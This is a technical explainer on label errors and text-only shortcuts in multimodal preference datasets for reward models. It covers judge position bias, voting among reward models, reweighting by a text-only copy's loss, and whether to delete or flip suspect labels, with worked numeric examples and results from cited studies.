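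Newer models still show position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each, with no option to declare a tie. Position decided the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. In *BayesJudge* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no position bias, while Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured whichever summary came second. Both tests used text summaries, so they don't show how common the bias is with images, but they suggest that builders should measure it for each judge they use.

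If the order is random and one answer is better, a verdict that depends only on position is wrong half the time. Rates of 24% and 53% would then mean that 12% and 26.5% of the labels are wrong. The actual harm is probably smaller, because judges tend to fall back on position when two answers are nearly equal. A fixed order is worse than a random one because, if one model's answers always come first, the bias becomes a preference for that model.

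A fixed answer order can also make a test unreliable. Zhang and colleagues report that the original evaluation of R1-Reward, a generative reward model, always put the chosen response first. Chen and colleagues list its scores as 71.9% on VL-RewardBench and 80.1% on Multimodal RewardBench, but it scored 50.8% and 53.0% when Zhang and colleagues evaluated it again. Position bias may not explain the whole difference, because R1-Reward also got stuck in repetitive loops and often gave no usable verdict.

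Judging every pair in both orders and discarding inconsistent verdicts removes most of the position bias but doubles the number of requests. Scoring each answer in a separate request removes the bias completely, but then the judge can't compare details side by side, and its scores may contradict its own pairwise verdicts, which *FairJudge* (2026) describes as a common failure. Rating several answers together, as in VLFeedback, takes the fewest requests, but *MLLM-as-a-Judge* found more hallucinations when models ranked a whole batch than when they compared two answers or scored one.

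### Rules that check only the final answer

A program that compares a final answer with the answer key has no position bias and is not affected by persuasive wording. But it checks only the last line, so MMPR's main recipe can label a response with faulty reasoning as preferred.

AI judges are much better than matching rules at catching faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. Chen and colleagues took easy questions that several models had answered correctly and planted one error in the reasoning without changing the final answer. A matching rule would pass both versions. As the last column of the M-JudgeBench table shows, GPT-5 picked the sound version in 96.8% of pairs when the planted error was a misreading of the image, and in 82.1% when it was a small slip, such as a miscopied symbol. Errors that arise naturally in hard problems are probably less obvious than planted ones in easy problems,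 so these rates likely overstate how often GPT-5 would catch natural errors.

Judges are weak on hard final answers but fairly good at checking reasoning, which an answer key can't be used for. The key is strong on those final answers, so there is good reason to show it to the judge.

### Weak open judges

Open models were poor judges when most of the public datasets came out. Zou and colleagues tested LLaVA-NeXT 34B, the judge behind RLAIF-V, under its other name, LLaVA-1.6 34B. It ignored the image when comparing whole answers, agreeing with people on 59.0% of pairs with the image and 60.0% without it. But people accepted 96.7% of the same model's labels when it checked single claims, so the size of the task mattered as much as the size of the judge.

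Open judges have since improved. On M-JudgeBench overall, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 39.6% and its successor Qwen3-VL-8B scores 50.8%, just above GPT-4o's 49.6%. Anyone rebuilding a dataset like RLAIF-V today could start with a much better judge of modest size, but would still need to check its verdicts on whole answers.

### Inconsistent human annotators

Human annotators see the clock that GPT-4V missed, but they disagree with each other about as often as they disagree with GPT-4V. If their errors are independent, 76% agreement means that each annotator gets about 14% of pairs wrong, and the 69% agreement on red-teaming prompts means about 19%. As with the text datasets, some of this disagreement is difference of opinion rather than error.

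Annotators find it harder to be consistent about images because a long description contains many details to check, and one annotator may check the cows' ears while another doesn't. Zhang and colleagues name inconsistency between annotators, along with cost, as a reason to look for alternatives to human labels. A large team makes this inconsistency worse unless several people label the same pair, because a dataset with one label per pair doesn't show where annotators disagree.

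### A pipeline that tries to prevent the errors

The construction pipeline in *DT2IT-MRM* deals with several of these causes before a pair enters the dataset. It has five steps:

1. Zhang and colleagues collect prompts that already have a reference answer. The prompts come from training datasets on charts, documents, science, geometry and safety.
2. They pick one model at random from a pool of six, which includes GPT-5-chat, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, and have it write all the candidate answers to a prompt. The candidates then share a style, so that style can't give the label away.
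3. GPT-5.2 sees all the candidates together with the reference answer. It writes its own answer, sets weights for six criteria and scores each candidate on each criterion from 0 to 10. The criteria are accuracy, helpfulness, completeness, language quality, creativity and ethics. The weighted average is the candidate's listwise score.
4. If all the candidates score low, a proprietary model writes a better one with the reference answer in view. If all score high, the original model answers again from a copy of the image with added noise, which produces worse answers.
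5. GPT-5.2 scores every candidate again, this time alone. This is the pointwise score. A pair stays in the dataset only if the same answer wins on both scores.

Using one writer for all the candidates, as in the second step, makes judging harder. In the M-JudgeBench table, every judge is less accurate when both responses come from the same writer, and GPT-5 drops from 67.7% to 56.8%. Using one writer removes a cue that a reward model could misuse, but also one that helps the judge, so the reference answer in the third step has to make up for the loss. A single writer also keeps GPT-5.2 from favouring its own family's answers, except when the better answers from the fourth step are included.

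The instructions tell GPT-5.2 to examine the image carefully and warn that the reference may contain errors and that order and length don't indicate quality. Creativity and ethics each get a 10 when the question doesn't call for them, so on most factual questions they add the same amount to every candidate's score.

In an invented example, a bar chart shows yearly sales, and the question is which year was best and by how much it led the year before. The reference answer is 2019, by 12 units. All three candidate answers give 2019, but the lead is 12 units in A, 15 in B and 9 in C.

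| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.40 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Completeness | 0.10 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Language quality | 0.10 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Creativity | 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ethics | 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Listwise score** | | **9.3** | **6.9** | **6.6** |
| **Pointwise score** | | **8.9** | **6.2** | **6.9** |

A scores higher than B and C both in the list and when GPT-5.2 scores the answers separately, so the filter keeps both of those pairs. B scores higher than C in the list but lower when they are scored separately, so the filter drops that pair. This is right because B and C are equally far off, and B's small lead may have come from its place in the list. The filter removes some near-ties along with the effects of position.

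Such a filter works less well when the two scores are wrong on the same pairs. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of pairs. If the errors are independent, both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%, so the filter keeps the 68% on which they agree, and about 6% of those have a reversed label. If half of each score's errors are shared, both are wrong on 10% of pairs, and 12.5% of the kept labels are reversed. A misread chart probably affects both scores, but answer order is unlikely to, because the pointwise request contains only one answer.

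### What each step added

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the data from three versions of the pipeline and measured overall accuracy on the three benchmarks.

| Pipeline | Pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Listwise scoring only | 355,000 | 76.1% |
| With more varied candidates | 405,000 | 76.9% |
| With pointwise agreement | 337,000 | 78.7% |

The last step raised accuracy by 1.8 points, about 110 of the 6,128 test pairs, while removing 68,000 training pairs. Accuracy rose on each of the three benchmarks, by 1.6 to 2.1 points. The gain from more varied candidates is smaller, about 50 test pairs. That change also added 50,000 training pairs, so variety may not be the only reason for the gain.

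Zhang and colleagues credit the last gain to less position bias and fewer unreliable pairs, but the experiment can't separate their effects. Dropping the 68,000 pairs with the smallest listwise gaps would have been a useful comparison, because it removes near-ties without using a second score. The reference answer was present in all three versions, so the experiment doesn't measure its contribution, although the M-JudgeBench results suggest that it is large for questions with a definite answer.

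This pipeline still relies on GPT-5.2 alone for the listwise scores, the pointwise scores and the weights. If GPT-5.2 misses the same object in both rounds, the two scores will agree on the wrong answer. The reference answer can reveal this mistake only if it mentions the object. The reference for a chart question usually contains everything that matters, but a long description can include many details that a short reference doesn't cover. For those details, the label again depends on how accurately GPT-5.2 interprets the image.

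## Correct labels that reward wording instead of image content

Even a perfect judge doesn't guarantee a good reward model, because correctly labelled pairs can still contain text-only shortcuts.

In a POVID example from Zhou and colleagues, the image shows two men in a small boat with a television. The chosen caption describes the scene correctly. The rejected caption is the same text with three mentions of fishing poles added by GPT-4V. The label is right because there are no fishing poles in the image. But a reward model can rank this pair correctly either by checking the image for fishing poles or by giving low scores to captions with extra details. The loss can be equally low either way, and the two methods rank answers differently only when a correct answer contains extra details.

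### Where the shortcuts come from

In POVID, GPT-4V edited the rejected side of every pair and never the chosen side, so any consistent pattern in its edits predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues asked it to add objects that often appear alongside those in the image, and to change relationships and attributes such as colour. Additions make text longer, which probably explains why the chosen answer is longer in only 31.5% of pairs.

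By contrast, *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chosen answer is longer in 59.8% of VLFeedback's pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. Always picking the longer answer would therefore match about two thirds of RLHF-V's labels but less than a third of POVID's.

A reward model trained on MM-RLHF could learn to recognise the style of stronger models instead of judging the answers. The dataset's answers about images come from a fixed set of four models, and *DT2IT-MRM* argues that the chosen ones often come from the stronger models. The correct answers that annotators wrote to break ties between poor ones add another cue, because they are always on the chosen side.

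Test scores fit this explanation. In *DT2IT-MRM*, a reward model trained on 50,000 MM-RLHF pairs scored 94.7% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which comes from the same data, but 51.2% on VL-RewardBench, barely better than guessing. A reward model trained on 50,000 pairs from the paper's own pipeline, where one model usually writes all the candidates for a prompt, scored 77.1% and 75.9%, respectively. Style may not be the only reason, because the two training sets also differ in their prompts and judges.

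A preference label doesn't record which difference between the answers decided it. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in text data by scoring each answer on one criterion, such as citing primary sources, and separately on overall quality. The method divides the criterion gap by the larger of the two gaps and drops pairs with a ratio below 0.6. A pair with a criterion gap of 4 is dropped if its overall gap is 8 (a ratio of 0.5) but can stay if its overall gap is 5 (a ratio of 0.8). At a fixed dataset size, pairs with high ratios trained better models than pairs with low ones. Faithfulness to the image could serve as the criterion for multimodal data, but only if the judge reads images reliably.

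### Removing the images

Li and colleagues measured how much reward models depend on images. They trained a discriminative reward model based on InternVL2-8B on each of three datasets and tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset that shared no images with the training pairs. They then removed the images from training, testing or both. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
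|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

Models that never received an image lost only 1.2 points on average. The last row is more worrying because those models had images throughout training and still hardly needed them.

Some text-only accuracy is legitimate because VLFeedback's ratings cover helpfulness and ethics, which a judge can partly assess from the text. But the text-only model matched 85.4% of GPT-4V's labels, while in the VLFeedback paper's much smaller human check, people who could see the images matched only 76%. The model had apparently learned patterns specific to GPT-4V's ratings as well as what makes an answer good.

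Answer length explains little of this reliance on wording. When Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in the test sets, text-only accuracy fell only slightly. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's informativeness bias as a judge fell only from 59.0 to 44.6 points when the answers had similar lengths. Matching lengths, as RLAIF-V does, therefore removes one cue but leaves others.

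### Testing on other datasets

The harm from a shortcut doesn't show when the test data contain the same shortcut, so Li and colleagues also tested each model, with images, on the other two datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Average accuracy fell from 91.4% within a dataset to 68.1% across datasets. The POVID model went from a perfect score on POVID to 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing.

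POVID's size doesn't explain its poor transfer. A model trained on only 3,000 of VLFeedback's 79,000 training instructions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for the full set. At VLFeedback's usual rate of almost five pairs per instruction, those 3,000 instructions provide about 14,500 pairs, slightly fewer than POVID has. The POVID model averaged 53.9%.

Shortcuts cause only part of the drop. The three datasets use different criteria, and some of VLFeedback's labels are wrong. A reward model trained on other data can't be expected to score close to 100% on them, so the RLHF-V model's 67.5% looks less bad.

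Li and colleagues define Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD) to isolate the effect of shortcuts. They train a text-only copy of the reward model on the same data, then split another dataset's test pairs by whether the copy ranks them correctly. SFD is the normal model's accuracy on the pairs the copy ranks correctly minus its accuracy on the rest. For example, if the copy ranks 60 of 100 pairs correctly, and the normal model gets 54 of those 60 right (90%) and 20 of the other 40 (50%), the normal model's SFD is 40 points.

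SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. So the normal models tended to fail where the text-only copies failed, even though they had the image. SFD somewhat overstates the dependence on wording, because test pairs with wrong labels tend to count as failures for both models.

Li and colleagues also slightly reworded both answers in a POVID pair. The normal and text-only models then both scored the wrong answer higher.

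### Why models learn the wording first

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, studied a simpler version of the problem with coloured images of handwritten digits. In 99% of the training images, the digit appeared in the colour assigned to it. A classifier trained to name the digit was 50.3% accurate on a test set without this link, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased images. A classifier trained to name the colour could have used the same link, but it lost almost no accuracy. Colour is easier to learn than digit shape, and a shortcut does damage when it is easier to learn than the intended task.

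The order of learning also matters. The loss on images that followed the colour rule dropped quickly. The loss on the exceptions rose at first and started to fall only after the other loss was near zero, by which time the classifier already relied on colour.

Wording is probably a shortcut in preference data, as colour can be in image data, because finding a pattern in a few sentences is easier than checking them against an image. Li and colleagues tried to make the images easier to use by dividing them into more sub-images. This improved transfer for the POVID and RLHF-V models, but raising the limit from 6 to 12 sub-images barely reduced SFD.

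### Smaller edits

Dataset builders can also make inserted errors less conspicuous. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, start from MMPR's chosen responses and have a model change visual details, such as a colour, count or position, while keeping the reasoning and the rest of the wording the same. An automatic check discards edits that fail to change the intended detail. They also make a third version that contains faulty reasoning as well.

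Existing judges recognised the versions with both kinds of error more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy dropped by over ten points when only the visual details were wrong. Training on the new data raised one judge's accuracy on purely visual errors from 76.6% to 85.7%. Some of this gain may come from recognising edited text, since the edited response is still always the worse one. But training also improved agreement with human rankings on ordinary benchmarks, so the judge learned more than how to spot edits.

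### Weighting pairs by the text-only loss

Li and colleagues think that builders can't remove every shortcut from a dataset, because people don't even notice many of them. They change the training instead. A text-only copy of the reward model trains alongside the main model on the same pairs, and each pair's loss in the main model gets the weight

weight = L_text / (L + L_text)

where L is the main model's Bradley-Terry loss on the pair and L_text is the text-only copy's. The weight is close to 0 when the text-only copy does much better than the main model, and close to 1 when it does much worse. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the main model can't lower its loss by manipulating it. After training, Li and colleagues discard the copy, and the main model runs at its usual cost.

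Take two pairs that the main model hasn't learned yet. It scores both answers equally, so L is 0.693.

- In the fishing-pole pair, the text-only copy has learned to distrust extra details and favours the chosen caption by 2 points. L_text is 0.127, and the weight is 0.127 / (0.693 + 0.127) = 0.15.
- In the pair about the train with four or six cars, the text-only copy has no basis for a choice. L_text is 0.693, and the weight is 0.50.

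The train pair gets more than three times as much weight. Once the main model can count the cars and scores the right answer 2 points higher than the wrong one, the train pair's weight rises to 0.85.

This weighting raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5% when the model was trained on one dataset and tested on another, and it reduced SFD in all six of these combinations. Accuracy fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%, when the training and test data came from the same dataset, as expected if the model relies less on each dataset's own patterns. Smaller models gained less when tested on a different dataset, with increases of 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 points at 4 billion.

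Li and colleagues also tested best-of-64 sampling. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers per question, the reward model picked one, and GPT-4o graded it.

| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, weighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, weighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
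| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, weighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

The weighted model did better in all nine comparisons. With standard training on RLHF-V, selected answers scored lower on MM-Vet than unselected ones, and weighting reversed this. But several gains are small, and GPT-4o is an imperfect grader because it favours informative answers itself.

### What happens to mislabelled pairs

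A high text-only loss can mean that judging the pair requires the image or that the label is wrong. The weight exceeds one half whenever the text-only copy has a higher loss than the main model, so the weight of a pair with a reversed label depends on both models' losses. In the table below, a positive gap means that a model agrees with the recorded label.

| Pair | Text-only gap | Main model's gap | Weight |
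|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, wording reveals it | 2 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Reversed label, wording contradicts it, main model undecided | −2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Same pair, main model also disagrees with the label | −2 | −2 | 0.50 |
| Same pair, main model has memorised the label | −2 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Correct label, only the image decides | 0 | 2 | 0.85 |
| Reversed label, only the image decides | 0 | −2 | 0.25 |

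The danger is greatest early in training, when the text-only copy has already learned the shortcut but the main model does not yet favour either response. At that point, a reversed label gets about five times the weight of a correct one of the same kind. If the main model later memorises the reversed label, its weight rises further. Li and colleagues trained for only one pass over the data, which limits memorisation.

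The main model's own loss offsets the problem once the model can read the image well enough for its scores to contradict the label. In the last two rows, a reversed label would have about 7.4 times the gradient of a correct one without weighting, and about 2.1 times with it. If one in five such labels is wrong, the score gap settles at about 3 points with weighting and 1.39 without, so here the weighting makes training more robust to noise.

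It should also help with judges whose errors depend on the wording. If a judge regularly prefers detailed captions with invented objects, the text-only copy learns this preference, so its loss on those pairs is low and the wrong labels get less weight.

Li and colleagues give a theoretical argument that supports the same conclusion. If both models have learned all they can, the weight is roughly 1/(2 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the uncertainty left by the text that the image resolves. If the image resolves all of it, the weight is 1. Neither text nor image helps predict a random label, so ρ is 0 and the weight is 1/2, its minimum. However, this argument describes the end of training, and the danger arises earlier.

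Li and colleagues report no experiment with deliberately flipped labels. Weighting helped on VLFeedback despite real label errors, but those results don't show how much noise the method can tolerate.

Results from image classification give more reason for caution. Nam and colleagues had introduced the same formula there, with a deliberately biased classifier in place of the text-only copy. In *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022), Ahn and Yun added wrong labels and found that, as noise increased, the method came to perform worse than ordinary training. It gave mislabelled ordinary images similar weights to correctly labelled exceptions. In *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023), random labels on 1% of the images made one debiasing method fail, while the others still got perfect results.

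Cleaning the labels first is also risky. Ahn and Yun tried several noise filters, which removed nearly all of about 5,000 wrong labels but also many of the exceptions that debiasing needs. Their alternative sets weights without using the labels, giving more weight to images on which the biased classifier is uncertain. Combined with a denoising step, it raised accuracy on coloured digits from 39.2% to 91.8% with 10% label noise and 1% exceptions.

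That idea doesn't carry over neatly to preference pairs. If a text-only copy confidently prefers the rejected answer, the pair would get a low weight because the copy isn't uncertain. The low weight is appropriate if the label is reversed, but not if the label is correct and the text shortcut points to the wrong answer. These correctly labelled pairs are the most useful ones for teaching a model to look at the image.

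The text-only copy has one advantage over a biased image classifier: without access to the image, it can learn exceptions to the bias only by memorising their text. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) found that even 1% of such exceptions in the training data can weaken the biased classifier's bias, which makes the weights less useful.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a newer method for text reward models, handles suspicious labels differently. It rewrites the chosen response to change its formatting, tone or wordiness but keep its content. During training, it gives less weight to pairs if the rewrite shifts the score gap a lot or scores below the rejected response. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, a text benchmark, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0%, with almost no change on the easy part. Computing the weights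 once before training did worse than using no weights.

DynaCF should also reduce the influence of reversed labels. If the model already scores the rejected response above the chosen one, it will usually score the rewrite below the rejected response too, so the pair gets less weight. Correct pairs that the model hasn't learned yet get less weight for the same reason. Liu and colleagues haven't tested the method on multimodal reward models, where a rewrite would have to preserve every claim about the image.

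## Voting among reward models, and whether to delete or flip suspect labels

Weighting leaves every wrong label in the dataset. To delete or correct labels, a curator first has to find the suspect ones, and a single reward model is unreliable for this because it also makes mistakes. A common approach is to combine the scores of several reward models.

### Preference strength

A pair's preference strength is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, averaged over several reward models. A clearly positive average supports the label, an average near zero suggests the two responses are about equally good, and a negative average suggests the label is reversed.

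The table shows invented gaps from five models for three pairs. The first is the train pair, labelled in favour of the answer with four cars. The second compares two equally accurate captions. The third is the VLFeedback pair in which GPT-4V missed the clock and preferred the answer that there was none.

| Pair | Gaps from the five models | Preference strength | Standard deviation | Votes against the label |
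|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 3.1, 2.4, 2.9, 1.8, 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.46 | 0 of 5 |
| Two captions | 0.4, −0.5, 0.3, 0.6, −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 2 of 5 |
| Clock | −2.0, −1.2, −2.6, 0.4, −2.1 | −1.5 | 1.05 | 4 of 5 |

The clock label is probably wrong, although one model supports it. A curator who used only that model would have kept the label.

Individual models vary a lot. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained on the same text data, whose scores for the same response had an average variance above 4, or a typical spread of about two points. Some of that spread is meaningless, because the Bradley-Terry loss constrains only the difference between two responses' scores. Averaging these differences instead of the raw scores removes the arbitrary part, but models can still differ in scale. A model with differences of 20 would dominate the average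 unless the curator rescales the scores or counts votes.

The voting reward models can even be trained on the noisy dataset itself. Shen and colleagues found that reward models keep most of their accuracy when 30% of the training labels are randomly flipped. Their scores can therefore still contradict many of the wrong labels they were trained on. This works only if the models haven't memorised those labels, because a memorised wrong label has a positive gap and goes undetected.

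### Where the method comes from

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced this measure for text data in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic-HH, all based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and changed only the order of the training pairs. About 25% of the pairs had a negative preference strength.

To check the measure, Wang and colleagues sorted validation pairs by strength and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of pairs near zero and only 16.4% of the 500 weakest. So most labels on the weakest pairs were probably wrong, but a slightly negative strength is little evidence that a label is wrong.

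Wang and colleagues then split the training set into tenths by strength and trained a separate reward model on each. On the validation set, the two lowest tenths produced models worse than guessing, and the next two produced models about as good as guessing. The other six all produced models better than guessing, but the highest tenth did not produce the best one. Training loss on its pairs fell quickly to zero, which they attribute to superficial patterns.

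They tried three treatments:

- **Flipping** the labels in the two lowest tenths turned harmful data into useful data. Models trained on the flipped pairs did much better on the validation set.
- **Soft labels** replace full confidence in the label with a probability of 1−α. The loss is then lowest at a gap of ln((1−α)/α), which is 2.2 for α = 0.1, so the model has no reason to push the scores further apart. This reduced the damage from wrong labels and the overfitting on the strongest pairs, but barely helped on near-ties.
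- **Adaptive margins** subtract the preference strength from the gap inside the sigmoid, so that a strong pair needs a larger gap. (The printed formula has the margin outside the sigmoid, where it would have no effect on training, presumably by mistake.) With a gap of 2 and a margin of 3, the slope of the loss rises from 0.119 to 0.731. Margins helped on almost all kinds of pairs, but only slightly on the strongest ones.

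On the full dataset, models trained the ordinary way or with only margins added scored highest on the original validation labels. Wang and colleagues read this as overfitting, because the same models' scores fluctuated on labels from GPT-4 and on the pairs where both sets of labels agreed. Models trained with flipped or soft labels were steadier on all three validation sets. They also made reinforcement learning more stable and clearly improved answers to harmful prompts, with a smaller gain on ordinary requests. GPT-4 models provided both the cleaner labels and the final grades, so a bias in GPT-4 could have affected both.

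### Keep, flip or delete

Suppose a share q of the labels in a group of suspect pairs is wrong. Keeping the labels gives an error rate of q, flipping them gives 1−q, and deleting the pairs adds no labels. The curator should therefore keep the labels if q is well below one half, flip them if q is well above one half, and delete the pairs if q is close to one half.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, 20,000 of them with wrong labels. A filter marks 30,000 pairs as suspect, of which 15,000 have wrong labels. Deleting the suspects leaves 70,000 pairs with 5,000 wrong labels, or 7.1%. By the rule of thumb for noisy pairs, the dataset was equivalent to 36,000 clean pairs before the deletion and is equivalent to about 51,000 afterwards, even though half of the deleted labels were correct. Flipping the suspect labels instead would correct 15,000 labels but make 15,000 correct ones wrong, leaving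 the total at 20,000 wrong labels.

The next table keeps the same 70,000 pairs and varies the error rate among the 30,000 suspect pairs. Each value is the number of clean pairs that would be as useful as the resulting dataset.

| Share of suspects that are wrong | Keep | Flip | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71,000 | 13,000 | 51,000 |
| 30% | 52,000 | 23,000 | 51,000 |
| 50% | 36,000 | 36,000 | 51,000 |
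| 70% | 23,000 | 52,000 | 51,000 |
| 90% | 13,000 | 71,000 | 51,000 |

Deletion is the best choice when q is between roughly 30% and 70%. Outside that range, deletion gives up some value but never does serious harm, whereas flipping a mostly correct group ruins the dataset. A curator who is unsure of q should therefore lean towards deletion. The calculation assumes that the remaining errors behave like random flips and that training gives every pair equal weight.

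It also assumes that each pair has a right answer. Yeh and colleagues describe an Anthropic-HH pair in which a user asks whether to rob a neighbour's house late at night, and both replies go along with the idea. Neither label is worth learning, so deleting the pair is the only useful treatment.

### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

The broadest test of these choices is the 2025 benchmark by Yeh and Li. They cleaned four text datasets with 13 methods, trained Llama3-8B on each version with DPO, and compared the results with training on the uncleaned data. The methods fall into three families:

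- GPT-4o scores both responses, and the method deletes or flips pairs that it ranks against the label.
- Reward models do the same. One version follows Wang and colleagues and averages the gaps of eight models trained on the dataset itself. Another uses six public reward models and acts on a pair if most of them, or all of them, vote against its label.
- Heuristics ignore the label or use it only indirectly. Some keep the most complex or most varied prompts, and others measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response.

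A separate reward model scored the trained models' answers. The table shows the average score for some of the methods, and higher is better within each column.

| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, delete | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Average gap, delete | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Majority vote, delete | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
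| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, delete | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Most complex prompts only | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Deleting by majority vote scored best on all four datasets. It did much better than deleting by the average gap, even though Yeh and Li chose the best of four deletion rates for that method. The public models had learned from other data, and some were far larger, up to 70 billion parameters, so they could catch errors that models trained on the dataset would reproduce. Voting also takes little compute; scoring the 160,800 training pairs of Anthropic-HH took less than six hours on four H200 processors.

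Five of the methods have both a deleting and a flipping version, giving 20 comparisons across the datasets, and deletion scored higher in 16 of them. Two of the four exceptions used unanimous votes. The keep-flip-delete analysis predicts this, because the labels flagged by a unanimous vote should contain the largest share of real errors. Yeh and Li also read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs whose labels the majority had voted against. Many had a vague prompt or just a greeting, which flipping the label can't fix, and some labels were correct.

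Deleting only the unanimous suspects nearly halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF, which is hard to explain. Every unanimous suspect is also a majority suspect, so deleting them should have brought part of the benefit of deleting all the majority suspects. Two other scoring models ranked the results in the same order, so the problem lies in the trained models and not in the scorer. The benchmark reports one result per setting, without the spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a few tenths may be luck.

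On some datasets, a different method wins under the second metric. GPT-4o compared answers to 200 prompts from the cleaned and uncleaned versions, and keeping only complex prompts had the highest rate of wins and ties on Anthropic-HH (76%) and PKU-SafeRLHF (78%). Because ties count as successes, a rate above 50% doesn't necessarily mean the cleaned version won more often than it lost. Deleting unanimous suspects from PKU-SafeRLHF still got 52.5%.

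When Yeh and Li varied the training algorithm, deletion by majority vote gave a higher average score than no cleaning in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and algorithm. When they tried four other base models, it helped in all eight cases on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF but in only three of eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

### How far this carries over to images

The benchmark uses DPO to train answering models, not reward models, and contains no images. Its finding that deleting suspect labels works better than flipping them probably also applies to multimodal reward models, because it follows from uncertainty about q and not from anything specific to text. Whether the ranking of methods also applies is much less certain.

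Multimodal evidence on q is scarce. The closest figure comes from VL-RewardBench, where human checkers rejected about 75% of the labels that four small models had all voted against. If the opposite preference was correct for every rejected label, flipping would be slightly better than deletion, but any ambiguous pairs among them would bring q closer to the range where deletion is better. Stronger voting models would change the 75% figure.

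Images also add a risk that text datasets don't have. Li and colleagues showed that reward models trained on VLFeedback, POVID or RLHF-V can predict most labels without the image. If all the voters rely on the same wording, they will vote against correctly labelled pairs in which the wording favours the worse response. Deleting those pairs removes the best evidence that the image matters, and flipping them directly trains the reward model to rely on wording. A text-only copy of each voter could help. If the copy gives nearly the same negative gap as the full model, the vote may reflect wording alone, and the pair is worth checking against the image.

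Zhang and colleagues have since applied voting to multimodal datasets. They flipped only the lowest-strength half of the negative pairs and checked the rest in other ways.

### Voters that make the same mistakes

Votes against a label are strong evidence only if the voters err independently. Suppose that 20% of labels are wrong and each voter judges 80% of pairs correctly. If two independent voters both reject a label, it is wrong with probability 80%. If five do, the probability is 99.6%, and flipping the label is clearly right. But if the five always make the same mistakes, their votes count as only one, and the probability is 50%, so flipping such labels adds as many errors as it fixes on average.

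Measurements put real panels closer to two votes than to five. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels per item as the reference. If k judges have errors with an average correlation r, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k−1)r)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or 2.6.

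The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those 319. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right when unanimous. Weighting the judges by reliability closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. Kohli got a similar result, 2.0 effective votes, on RewardBench preference pairs, which are closer to a reward model's task.

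Choosing voters from different families helps a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data and found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Both studies used text judges prompted to give a verdict, so the numbers for multimodal reward models could be higher or lower.

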